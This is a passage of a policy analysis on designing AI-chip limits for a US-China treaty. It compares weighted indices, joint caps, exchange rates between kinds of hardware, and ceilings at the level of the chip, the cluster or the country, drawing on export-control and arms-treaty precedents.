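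An index can be accurate for a fixed set of programs. McCalpin fitted a formula based on arithmetic and memory bandwidth to 939 published results from a standard test suite, and its estimates were typically within 16%. But the fit was specific to that suite, and even for that suite the weights changed between rounds of the work. For processors with a large cache (fast memory on the chip), the best estimate was 0.16 bytes of memory traffic per operation, while an earlier round had used 0.33, with a different cutoff for "large".

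The effect on a treaty could be much bigger. Suppose arithmetic alone limits the speed of training and memory bandwidth alone limits the speed of generation. The parties adopt McCalpin's type of formula when generation takes up 10% of an H100 fleet's time. An H20 then counts as 0.16 of an H100, so a party may hold 6,104 H20s in place of 1,000 H100s. Some years later, developers rely on reinforcement learning and generation takes up 90% of the time. Each H20 now does 70% of an H100's work, so the party has the equivalent of about 4,290 H100s without buying any more chips. A joint cap would have allowed the party 837 H20s, which could not outperform 1,000 H100s at any mix of the two jobs.

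Changes in chips also alter an index, even if the work stays the same. At the doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip five years after the H100 would have about 11 times its arithmetic and 2.8 times its memory bandwidth. If an index measured both relative to the H100 and added them with equal weight, arithmetic would make up 80% of the new chip's score. The index would then be close to a cap on arithmetic, the kind of limit it was supposed to improve on.

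### Each side has its own favorite weights

Under an index, a party benefits from a low weight on whatever its hardware has plenty of. Suppose one party owns H100s, another owns H20s, and the treaty uses a weighted sum. The H100 is the reference, so it counts as 1 whatever the weights. With 80% of the weight on arithmetic, the second party may hold 2,790 H20s. With 80% on memory bandwidth, it may hold 1,015. The H20 owner therefore wants more weight on arithmetic and can point to training as justification, while the H100 owner wants more weight on memory bandwidth and can point to generation.

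Even with equal weights, the result of a weighted sum depends on the reference chip. The sum allows 1,488 H20s in place of 1,000 H100s if the H100 is the reference, but 3,763 if the H20 is. With a geometric mean, the allowance is 2,366 H20s in both cases, because changing the reference multiplies every fleet's score by the same number. But the parties would still have to agree on the weights, and the geometric mean permits very lopsided fleets.

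Parties will still disagree under separate ceilings, because each will want a high ceiling on the dimension it has most of. But a government can compare a proposed ceiling with the hardware it already owns, which is easier than judging whether memory bandwidth deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

### Two formulas for computer exports

Governments have already regulated computers with a single calculated score. From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers for export by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP combined only different kinds of arithmetic and different numbers of processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), neither CTP nor its successor depended on memory or on input and output.

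*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found that the controls missed many important military uses because CTP didn't reflect what those uses needed, such as communication between computers. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that CTP left out memory retrieval times, interconnection methods and the speed of internal data channels. Experts whom the Defense Department convened in 1997 thought a computer's real performance could differ from its CTP rating by a factor of two.

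Linked computers were a bigger problem. Exporters needed a license to sell China or Russia a computer above 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had already connected ordinary machines into clusters of about 70,000. *Category 4*, a US export control list from the CTP years, sets a threshold of 6,500 MTOPS for computers and a separate one of 1.25 gigabytes per second for equipment that links them. But officials and industry representatives told GAO that networking hardware was by then so cheap and widespread that new controls on it would be extremely difficult.

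The rating also became harder to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) had to issue special guidance for machines with non-uniform memory access, in which a processor reaches some parts of the memory faster than others. For some computers, the calculation required confidential design details, and experts still disagreed about the answer. Meanwhile, ordinary products kept exceeding the thresholds. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the government raised the licensing level for countries such as China from 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 to 190,000 in March 2002. By then, a popular type of server with 32 Intel processors rated 190,000.

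In 2006, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP. The United States and Japan had proposed it, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, accepted it unanimously. APP is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. Officials based the weights on the share of peak speed that each type reached on applications they cared about. The threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector computer could do up to 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and other computers could do up to 2.5 trillion.

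APP's weights may have served partly as a proxy for memory bandwidth. GAO reports that a Defense Department official had suggested using the bandwidth between processor and main memory to identify traditional supercomputers, which needed a lot of bandwidth. APP identified much the same machines through its definition of a vector processor. But that definition had strict cutoffs, including at least eight registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. On a literal reading, a processor whose registers each held 63 numbers would have counted a third as much.

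APP deals with the connections between processors by deciding which ones to add together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include two systems with processors of the same speed, each rated 0.00156:

- In a cluster of four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, a standard network, only one server counts. The rating is 0.00624 whether the cluster has ten servers or ten thousand.
- In a Cray XT3, a supercomputer with its own specially designed network, every processor counts. With 1,024 processors, the rating is 1.6.

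If the Ethernet cluster also had 1,024 processors, the Cray's rating would be 256 times the cluster's. The Cray's network made it more useful for some work, but not nearly 256 times more useful. According to GAO, clusters of ordinary components reached up to about a third of the performance of the best parallel supercomputers. The rule reflected what the government thought it could control. Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and officials cited them when they set the threshold.

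Officials had also considered an index like one a hardware treaty might use, since some of the alternatives proposed after 1999 would have added memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both to the formula. According to the Federal Register notice, every alternative either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. This is the closest precedent for a composite index of hardware dimensions, and the governments involved chose a simpler formula.

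APP turned out to miss some powerful AI chips because it leaves out operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. CTP had included them, which overstated the scientific ability of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, so APP dropped them. But AI works mainly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit units have become a lower priority in Nvidia's data-center chips. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, so a chip built only for AI could be among the most powerful in the world and still score zero. TPP, the current US measure, counts the short operations again.

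### One number or several ceilings?

A single rating is convenient for an export official who has to decide whether a machine needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some supporters of CTP also argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that no parameter could adequately measure a system's performance.

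The main advantage of an index for a treaty is flexibility. Each side could design its fleet to suit its own industry, and a party with unusual chips wouldn't have to stop far below the permitted capability. The parties could also tighten the whole agreement by lowering one number.

A benchmark, a standard program that measures a machine's actual speed, could replace the formula. That would avoid the argument over weights, but experts told GAO that results change with the operating system, that the industry would never agree on which benchmark to use, and that designers could get around any particular one. A country that wanted a larger allowance would also have a reason to make its machines perform badly on the test.

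Separate ceilings are easier to understand than an index and need no weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory confirms a chip's specifications, and officials can compare its arithmetic and memory bandwidth with the two ceilings without weighing one against the other. Mistakes also do less damage under separate ceilings, because a party that understates its memory by 10% gains only that extra memory, whereas under an index it could add arithmetic instead.

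The choice between an index and a joint cap depends mostly on how confident the parties are about future uses of the hardware. An index would waste less capability if they could predict the mix of training and generation for the life of the treaty. The history of CTP and APP gives little reason for such confidence, since officials changed their minds about short operations twice in about 30 years. A joint cap with a safe corner is more cautious because it doesn't depend on that prediction, but it is harder on a party whose chips are far from the reference.

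A treaty could also combine the two rules. For example, it might cap the equally weighted sum at 1 and each dimension at 1.25. The party with H20s could then hold 1,046 of them, compared with 837 under the joint cap and 1,488 under the sum alone. Even if the weights were wrong, its advantage over 1,000 H100s could not exceed 25%, whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limited the job. The parties would still have to negotiate the weights, but they would have less to gain or lose from them.

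## May a party trade one kind of hardware for another under a common ceiling?

A joint cap forbids trades between dimensions, while an index allows any trade that fits its formula. A treaty could also keep separate ceilings but let a party exceed one by giving up something under another. The exchange rate is how much of one limited item a party must give up to hold one more unit of another. Arms negotiators call the broadest such permission "freedom to mix", which lets a party choose its own combination of limited items under a common total.

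Governments want the right to make such trades because their military forces differ, their plans change, and few of them would let a rival decide which weapons they hold. AI hardware fleets also change quickly. A government that had fixed its mix of chips in 2023 would have wanted more memory bandwidth by 2025, when training involved generating far more text.

### The argument in 1969

Before the SALT talks began, US officials studied whether each country should be free to replace land-based missiles with submarine-based ones under a fixed total. The study, which the National Security Archive has published, gives arguments for and against. Supporters wanted the option in case silos became easy to destroy, because submarines are hard to find. They also thought that, even if nobody used it, the option could discourage each country from building weapons to destroy silos, since the other could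 respond by moving its missiles to sea.

Opponents replied that anyone who spotted a new submarine would have to check that an equal number of other launchers had gone to tell whether it was a legal substitution or an illegal addition. They also expected "heavy pressure" on each side to make substitutions in case the other did, so both could end up spending more for little extra security.

Both objections apply to AI chips. An inspector who finds a new hall of inference chips learns little about compliance without knowing what the owner retired in exchange.

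### Old launchers for new submarines

SALT I allowed a narrow version of this trade. The United States could add up to 54 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 210, by dismantling older launchers. The protocol, reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists website, required the older launchers to be either land-based ones of a type deployed before 1964 or ones on older submarines. Neither country could trade submarine launchers for new land-based ones, because the agreement banned new land-based silos. Dismantling had to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials.

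Launchers could be exchanged one for one, whatever their quality. The 1969 study had noted that many Soviet land-based missiles were poorly protected and that moving them to sea could make the Soviet force harder to destroy. The Soviet Union could therefore improve its force without increasing its total. According to *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Moorer)* (1971), the heads of the US Army and Air Force objected to this in advance. They thought it "militarily undesirable" to let the Soviet Union replace aging launchers under an overall limit, and wanted all construction to stop. But they accepted a complete freeze for only about two years, after which they wanted freedom to mix if the talks had produced nothing better.

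Later treaties gave the parties more choice. SALT II gave each side "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates" within its nested sublimits (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project). A side could leave its allowance of land-based MIRVed missiles unused and put more on submarines, but it couldn't exceed the land-based sublimit by giving up submarine missiles. The 2002 Moscow Treaty (also from the American Presidency Project) set a single range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and let each side decide how to deploy them, a freedom that New START kept.

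The Congressional Research Service links New START's lack of sublimits to better relations between the United States and Russia, which cared more about continuing to cooperate than about blocking every possible evasion. If that is right, the United States and China would probably start with less freedom to mix types of hardware than New START allowed for weapons.

### Cruisers and the ten percent rule

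The clearest precedent for a limited trade comes from warships. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. Cruisers, which are smaller and faster, could not displace more than 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a country could build as many as it liked.

Navies responded by building cruisers right up to those limits. In 1924 Congress passed a bill for eight cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, according to *Peace and Disarmament*. By the 1927 Geneva naval talks, Time magazine counted 14 such ships for Britain, four for Japan, three for France and two each for Italy and the United States. *Warships After London* says France and Japan used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller allowance of capital ships.

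The treaty was one of several causes. Britain also wanted cruisers to guard its trade routes, and its prime minister hoped building them would reduce unemployment. The treaty influenced the design because a cruiser well below the size limit would have been at a disadvantage against one that reached it.

At Geneva, the Americans wanted as many of the largest cruisers as they liked within a total tonnage, while Britain wanted to limit their number (Hansard, 1927). The talks failed. France then proposed a compromise, according to a newspaper report (*Limitation of Navies*, Papers Past). Each country would declare a total tonnage and a tonnage for each category of ship, and could later move perhaps 10% between categories after giving notice.

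The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, preferred fixed categories because each country would then know what the others were planning. France's André Tardieu answered that categories suited the large naval powers, while a single total was better for smaller navies. Britain would accept transfers only among the least powerful ships.

The 1930 London treaty mostly followed the British view. Article 17, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers. The limit was 10% of the allowed tonnage of the category receiving the transfer. A parliamentary copy at the National Library of New Zealand has the same percentage. The last two rows below apply it to each country's allowance:

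| Tons allowed | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Most that could move into light cruisers | 14,350 | 19,220 | 10,045 |
| Most that could move into destroyers | 15,000 | 15,000 | 10,550 |

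A country could not use a transfer to gain heavy cruisers or submarines. France, which had proposed the idea, didn't join this part of the treaty.

### Where an exchange rate comes from

The London treaty also contained an explicit exchange rate. The United States could build 18 heavy cruisers, but it could replace each of the last three with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A heavy cruiser was 10,000 tons, so the rate was about 1.5 tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser given up.

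The negotiators seem to have chosen this rate to make the American and British cruiser fleets equal on paper, rather than deriving it from a technical study. If the United States gave up all three ships, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones. The total of 338,998 tons would be two tons less than Britain's. It would also have 15 heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain.

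They had also bargained over the exchange rate. An American proposal from February 1930, reported on Papers Past, offered Britain a 42,000-ton advantage in small cruisers in return for three more large American cruisers, or 14,000 tons per ship. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had already called the planned equality a fiction, though a harmless one if countries kept their promise not to go to war.

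In April 1929, Gibson proposed for the United States "equivalent values" that would account for speed and other qualities as well as tonnage, according to Papers Past's *Naval Tonnage*. President Hoover devised a formula, and Gibson offered to show it to other governments in confidence. Time reported that the disarmament commission adjourned without debating the formula, and that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it.

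A negotiated exchange rate between kinds of hardware can still be useful if both sides care more about equality than about exact fighting strength. It is riskier in an agreement meant to keep capability below a fixed level, because the rate then has to reflect what the hardware can do.

### Three designs for AI chips

The AI provisions that follow are design options, and no known draft treaty contains them. A cap in H100-equivalents already lets a party mix different chip models, but it converts between them only by their arithmetic capacity.

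Suppose that a treaty allows a party 1,000 H100s and considers how many H20s it may hold in their place. There are at least three ways to do this:

- **Full freedom under a total.** The party may hold any mix with a combined TPP of 1,000 H100s.
- **Freedom within a sublimit.** The same total applies, but memory-rich chips such as the H20 may make up at most 10% of it.
- **A bounded transfer at a fixed rate.** The party may give up at most 100 H100s and receives two H20s for each.

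The table shows the fleet with the most memory bandwidth under each design. An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic and 119% of its memory bandwidth.

| Design | H100s | H20s | Arithmetic (in H100s) | Memory bandwidth (in H100s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full freedom | 0 | 6,689 | 1,000 | 7,987 |
| Sublimit of 10% | 900 | 668 | 1,000 | 1,698 |
| Bounded transfer | 900 | 200 | 930 | 1,139 |

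Full freedom is best for a party with unusual hardware or uncertain plans, but it leaves the most room for substitution. The sublimit still uses arithmetic as its exchange rate, so it limits the damage from a bad rate without correcting the rate. The bounded transfer is the tightest in this example because it has both a stricter rate and a limit on volume. With a rate of 6.7 H20s per H100, it would allow nearly the same fleet as the sublimit.

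The sublimit and the transfer also require a definition of a memory-rich chip. The London treaty separated heavy from light cruisers by the size of their guns. For chips, the measure could be 16-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth, which is 296 for the H100 and 37 for the H20. A line at 100 would separate these two, but a company could design a chip with a ratio of 101, which would count as a training chip despite having far more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than an H100.

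### How a wrong rate raises capability

Now suppose that the party uses 600 of its 1,000 H100s for training, where arithmetic is the limit, and 400 for generating text, where memory bandwidth is the limit. The treaty gives it full freedom at the TPP rate, so each H100 it gives up buys 6.7 H20s. It can use the trade to increase either activity:

| | Chips for training | Chips for generating text | Total TPP (in H100s) | Training | Text generated |
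| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 600 H100s | 400 H100s | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Trade for more text | 600 H100s | 2,675 H20s | 1,000 | 100% | 799% |
| Trade for more training | 949 H100s | 335 H20s | 999 | 158% | 100% |

In the last row, 335 H20s generate as much text as the 400 H100s did but use only 50 H100s' worth of the TPP allowance. The party can use almost all of the remaining 350 H100s' worth for training on H100s. It then trains 58% faster without generating less text or exceeding the ceiling.

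The correct rate for this job is 335 ÷ 400, or 0.84 H20s per H100. At that rate, the party gains nothing in text generation and loses arithmetic capacity. It might still want the trade, because at the prices used earlier, 335 H20s cost about $4 million and 400 H100s cost $10–12 million.

But no rate is correct for every job. The example assumes that memory bandwidth alone limits generation. With enough simultaneous users, arithmetic can become the limit, and then 6.7 H20s are worth about one H100. The correct rate could be anywhere between 0.84 and 6.7, depending on how the party uses its chips. The cautious choice is 0.84, because at that rate a party can't gain arithmetic or memory bandwidth by trading. A higher rate gives the party more freedom but relies on a guess about future workloads.

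### Limiting the damage from a bad rate

A transfer band, like the London treaty's 10%, limits how much a party can trade. Its main advantage is that negotiators can get the exchange rate badly wrong and still control the total. Even at the TPP rate, a party that could trade only 100 of its 1,000 H100s would raise its memory bandwidth by 70%, compared with about 700% if it could trade them all.

The objection is that a narrow band gives the least help to the party that needs flexibility most, because a country with mainly memory-rich chips can't convert its allowance 10% at a time. A renewable band would allow much more than 10% in total, since a party that converted 10% of its remaining H100s every year would have converted 65% of its original stock after ten years. The London treaty set its limit as a percentage of the allowed tonnage, and a hardware treaty could likewise set one maximum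 for its whole duration.

A one-way conversion rule allows trades only toward the hardware that the parties consider less dangerous. SALT I had such a rule for submarines, and the London treaty had one that let the United States swap heavy cruisers for light ones. The obvious version for AI would let a party convert training chips into inference chips but not the reverse.

A one-way rule works only if the parties know which direction of trade is safer. It would have allowed the trade in the example above, from H100s to H20s. Reinforcement learning also makes the distinction between training and inference chips less clear. A party that can't reverse a trade may be reluctant to make one, which defeats much of the purpose of allowing trades.

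Any trade also needs a deadline for retiring the old hardware. The London treaty let a navy keep an old ship fit for service for up to six months after completing its replacement. Six months would be much too long for chips. In that time, 400 H100s at full speed could do about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the total at which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban a training run. Owners should disconnect the old chips before they switch on the new ones, even though this interrupts service.

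The parties could also revise the rate every year or two as chips and workloads change, but a revision would affect hardware they had already bought. If the rate fell from 6.7 H20s per H100 to two, the party with 600 H100s and 2,675 H20s would hold the equivalent of 1,937 H100s under a ceiling of 1,000. It would have to retire 1,875 of its H20s, so it would probably veto the change. Letting it keep them would make the old rate's error permanent and encourage both sides to buy chips before each review.

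A duty to review can be weak. Under SALT II, a joint commission could consider changes in the strategic situation, but both governments had to agree to any amendment. A hardware treaty could instead let each exchange rate expire. If the parties failed to agree on a new rate, neither could make further trades, and the separate ceilings would remain. This would at least prevent new trades at an outdated rate, though a party that had already made all the trades it wanted would have little reason to negotiate.

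## Should the limits apply to a chip, a cluster or a country?

Before two countries can agree on limits, they have to decide whether the limits apply to each chip, each cluster (a group of chips that work together on the same job) or all the hardware a country holds.

| Level | What a ceiling stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Any single chip above the ceiling | The number of chips |
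| Cluster | Too much computing power in one system | The number of clusters |
| Country | Growth of the whole fleet beyond the ceiling | How much of the fleet works as one system |

The Washington Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, just as a ceiling on each chip would not limit the number of chips. The London treaty later added limits on total cruiser tonnage.

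Three illustrative rules show how large the gaps can be for AI hardware:

- No chip may exceed a TPP of 2,400. A party could still buy ten million H20s, which have as much arithmetic as 1.5 million H100s, and connect them all.
- No cluster may exceed 1,000 H100-equivalents. A party could build 10,000 such clusters and have ten million H100-equivalents in total.
- No country may exceed one million H100-equivalents. A party could put them all in one cluster, which at full speed would do 10^26 operations in 28 hours. A cluster of 1,000 would need more than three years.

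Operators can easily split inference among many clusters, because each user's conversation can stay inside one cluster. Training a single large model is harder to split. A cluster ceiling therefore mainly limits the size and speed of individual training runs, while a national ceiling limits how much AI a country can run.

The United States and China need caps on national totals if they want fleets of comparable size. They also need caps on individual clusters if they want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because a small part of a national fleet might be enough to train a model with that ability.

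### Supercomputers defined by volume

US export law already has a threshold for clusters. Sellers need a license to supply certain chips for a "supercomputer" in China, even if the chips fall below the per-chip thresholds. IFP quotes the definition of a supercomputer as a computing system that can do at least 100 petaFLOP (100,000 teraFLOP) per second at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOP per second at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) or less.

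IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million, so they would have had to split them into about 500 clusters to stay below it. Together, those clusters would have had as much arithmetic as 200,000 H100s, but none would have counted as a supercomputer under the definition.

IFP doubted that the buyers would do this, because larger clusters are more efficient. It estimated that the Chinese company Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s. A threshold of this size would slow such a project considerably, but a patient developer could still finish it.

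The volume test is meant to identify chips that are close enough together to work as one machine. IFP points out that the definition is unclear about whether to include cooling systems and how much floor space to count. Including more of either increases the measured volume, and a system that needs more than 41,600 cubic feet to reach the threshold is exempt. IFP estimates that 2,700 H20s in a standard layout take up about 15,300 cubic feet, so an owner could get near the boundary by giving each chip 2.7 times as much space, possibly without slowing the network between the chips.

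The performance test has a similar problem. IFP rated the H20 at 74 teraFLOP per second, which the chip reaches in a mode that accepts 32-bit numbers but multiplies them less precisely. Using its ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 teraFLOP per second would raise the threshold from about 2,700 chips to about 4,500. Like Adjusted Peak Performance, the definition does not count the 8-bit and 16-bit operations that AI mostly uses.

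### Clusters defined by their network

Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required American developers to report large clusters to the government. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. Unlike TPP, operations per second aren't adjusted for precision, so about 50,500 H100s would reach the threshold at 8 bits.

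The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule for carrying out the order also had a networking test. It covered only clusters whose connections ran at more than 300 gigabits per second, or 37.5 GB/s. A cluster had to meet both conditions, so a larger one with slower connections would not have had to be reported.

Developers also had to report any training run above 10^26 operations. At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold would need less than 12 days for such a run, and a cluster half that size would need 23 days. So the government could have received a report about a training run but none about the smaller cluster that ran it. Limits on training runs and limits on clusters can't fully replace each other.

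### The 2026 rule on linked data centers

A cluster no longer has to fit in one building. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters across several sites, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. A definition based on physical volume or a single address would count such a cluster as several smaller ones.

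The November 2026 export rule on remote use deals with this by adding sites together. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if selling it those chips required a license.

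Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and provides for case-by-case review of applications.

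The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP allows 757 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had 2.7 times the permitted TPP. At full 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about 15 days to do 10^24 operations.

The threshold is based on how much computing a data center supplies to these customers, not on its total size. A site with 100,000 H100s is below the threshold if Chinese companies use only 700 of them.

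Memory doesn't count either. A data center could supply 757 H200s instead of 757 H100s, with almost the same TPP but about 107 TB of memory instead of 61 TB. Adding up chips across sites therefore doesn't prevent this substitution if the sum covers only arithmetic.

The rule probably also has a gap for weaker chips. Morrison Foerster's list of the export categories the rule covers doesn't include the lower categories in which IFP places the H20. Under those classifications, the new license requirement wouldn't apply to a data center full of H20s, although other restrictions might. If a cluster limit counts only chips above a per-chip threshold, any weakness in that threshold also weakens the cluster limit.

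The rule's scope also depends on the meaning of "linked". Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Large cloud companies routinely move work and data between sites, so a broad reading could combine most of a company's data centers into one. In a treaty, a cluster ceiling would then come close to being a ceiling on each company. A narrow reading could let a company separate its sites on paper to keep them below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule adds them together.

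### The covered chip cluster

A much lower threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. It is the organization behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A published version of the treaty's definitions, *Article II*, describes a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,440). Chips count as networked if any one of three things is true:

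- They are physically in the same place.
- The combined bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 gigabits per second (about 3 GB/s).
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would qualify. So would one GB200 NVL72 or one CloudMatrix 384.

Meeting any one of the three tests is enough to fall under the definition, so an owner couldn't avoid it by slowing the network between chips in the same building, which the 2024 proposal might have allowed. The test for joint workloads also covers distant sites that train a model together over slow connections, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were cooperating.

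These networking tests determine which chips to add together, but the total counts only arithmetic, so none of them caps networking. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H800s and a cluster of 1,000 H100s both count as 1,000 H100-equivalents, although the H100s have more than twice the interconnect bandwidth. A joint cap meant to limit interconnect would need a separate ceiling on it.

The thresholds differ enormously in size:

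| Threshold | Status | H100-equivalents | Time to do 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US supercomputer definition | Export rule | About 400 | 29 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | Ended in January 2025 | About 101,000 | 3 hours |
| Data centers serving Chinese companies | Export rule since November 2026 | 757 | 15 days |
| Covered chip cluster | Proposal | 16 | 2 years |

The times assume full speed at 16 bits. The first row uses IFP's count of 2,700 H20s, converted by TPP.

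The thresholds differ mostly because crossing them has different consequences. The executive order only required a report, so the government could limit the requirement to a few very large clusters. The export rules require a license, and MIRI's draft requires registration and monitoring. A cluster above any of the four thresholds can still be legal, so none of them is a fixed ceiling like those in a joint cap.

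MIRI's drafters set the cluster threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly because few private individuals own that many H100s and because smaller clusters would be harder to find. They accept that the threshold might have to fall. It would also become stricter without amendment as chips improved. At the doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a single chip would reach 16 H100-equivalents about six years after the H100 appeared, and the threshold would then apply to individual chips.

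### Adding memory to the cluster threshold

In May 2026 Rahman, who also works at MIRI, proposed counting memory as well. A cluster would need to be registered if it exceeded 16 H100s in either arithmetic or memory capacity (1,280 GB of HBM).

Rahman's reason is that a cluster of memory-rich chips can hold a much larger model while staying below a threshold based only on arithmetic. For instance, 16 H200s can do as much arithmetic as 16 H100s but have more memory, 2,256 GB in total. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits using only hardware below the monitoring thresholds, though at greater expense.

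According to the same simulations, the memory limit would make this harder in three ways. The largest model a developer could train within one unregistered cluster would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Producing a model of the same quality would take about five times as many clusters. A training run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50% more.

Rahman's figures imply that training takes about 14 GB of memory per billion parameters (1,280 ÷ 91), while a finished model stored at 8 bits takes only about 1 GB per billion. A cluster with 1,280 GB could therefore hold a finished model with more than a trillion parameters, with almost no room left for users' conversations. So the memory limit restricts training a model far more than running a finished one.

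These estimates are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to models and networks many times larger. Rahman expects the general conclusion to hold but doubts the exact values at the largest scales.

The cost increase is also modest. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, better methods would take under five months to offset a 50% increase, though the draft treaty's restrictions on research should slow that progress.

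The larger number of clusters probably matters more than the cost. Every extra site requires purchases, buildings and staff, and each of these gives investigators another chance to detect a violation. Rahman doesn't expect the memory limit to make violations impossible and rates its effectiveness as medium against both governments and private groups. The limit is meant to work alongside a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

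The burden on ordinary users would be small. A workstation with four to eight chips is well below the limit, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM. Rendering farms that use ordinary graphics memory would also be exempt, because the limit counts only HBM. That exemption could become a weakness if chip designers found a way to train large models with other kinds of memory.

*Article II*, one version of MIRI's draft, counts only arithmetic. The version by Scher and colleagues includes a 1,280 GB memory limit and has the form that Rahman recommends.

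Rahman also considered limiting the internet bandwidth of AI sites but rejected the idea. Governments would have to slow ordinary households' connections far below current speeds, and a state could easily get around the limit. Interconnect between distant sites is therefore a poor candidate for a ceiling, even if capping the links within a cluster is workable.

### Totals for a whole country

The United States has also tried to limit the chips that entire countries could obtain. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the strictest. For the countries in between, the rule capped the total TPP of the advanced chips that companies could export to them over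 three years.

The government never enforced the rule. After protests from industry and allied countries, it announced in May 2025 that it would not, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. There is therefore no evidence of how countries would have used their allocations, or whether they would have made the most of them by choosing chips with more memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to set allocations for later years because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing. A government that sets limits alone can wait like this, but parties to a treaty would have to agree in advance on what happens when the first allocations run out. Otherwise, one of them could demand concessions for renewing the treaty.

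The rule limited exports over a period, not the hardware a country has at any one time. One exception, which JD Supra describes, let a recipient obtain chips up to a maximum TPP each calendar year. A recipient that used the full amount for five years would have five times the yearly maximum, minus any chips it had retired. A treaty to keep two fleets at a fixed size would have to count installed and stored chips, not just deliveries.

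A national total also requires a rule for deciding which country a chip belongs to. Suppose an American company owns 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company:

- By location, the chips count toward Malaysia's total.
- By ownership, they count toward the American total.
- By use, they count toward the Chinese total.

A treaty between the United States and China that counted chips by location would not cover these chips, so both sides could expand abroad without limit. US rules have used all three methods. The AI Diffusion Rule's national allocations depended on where the chips went. Its limits on certain trusted companies depended on who owned the chips, and included those owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. The November 2026 rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

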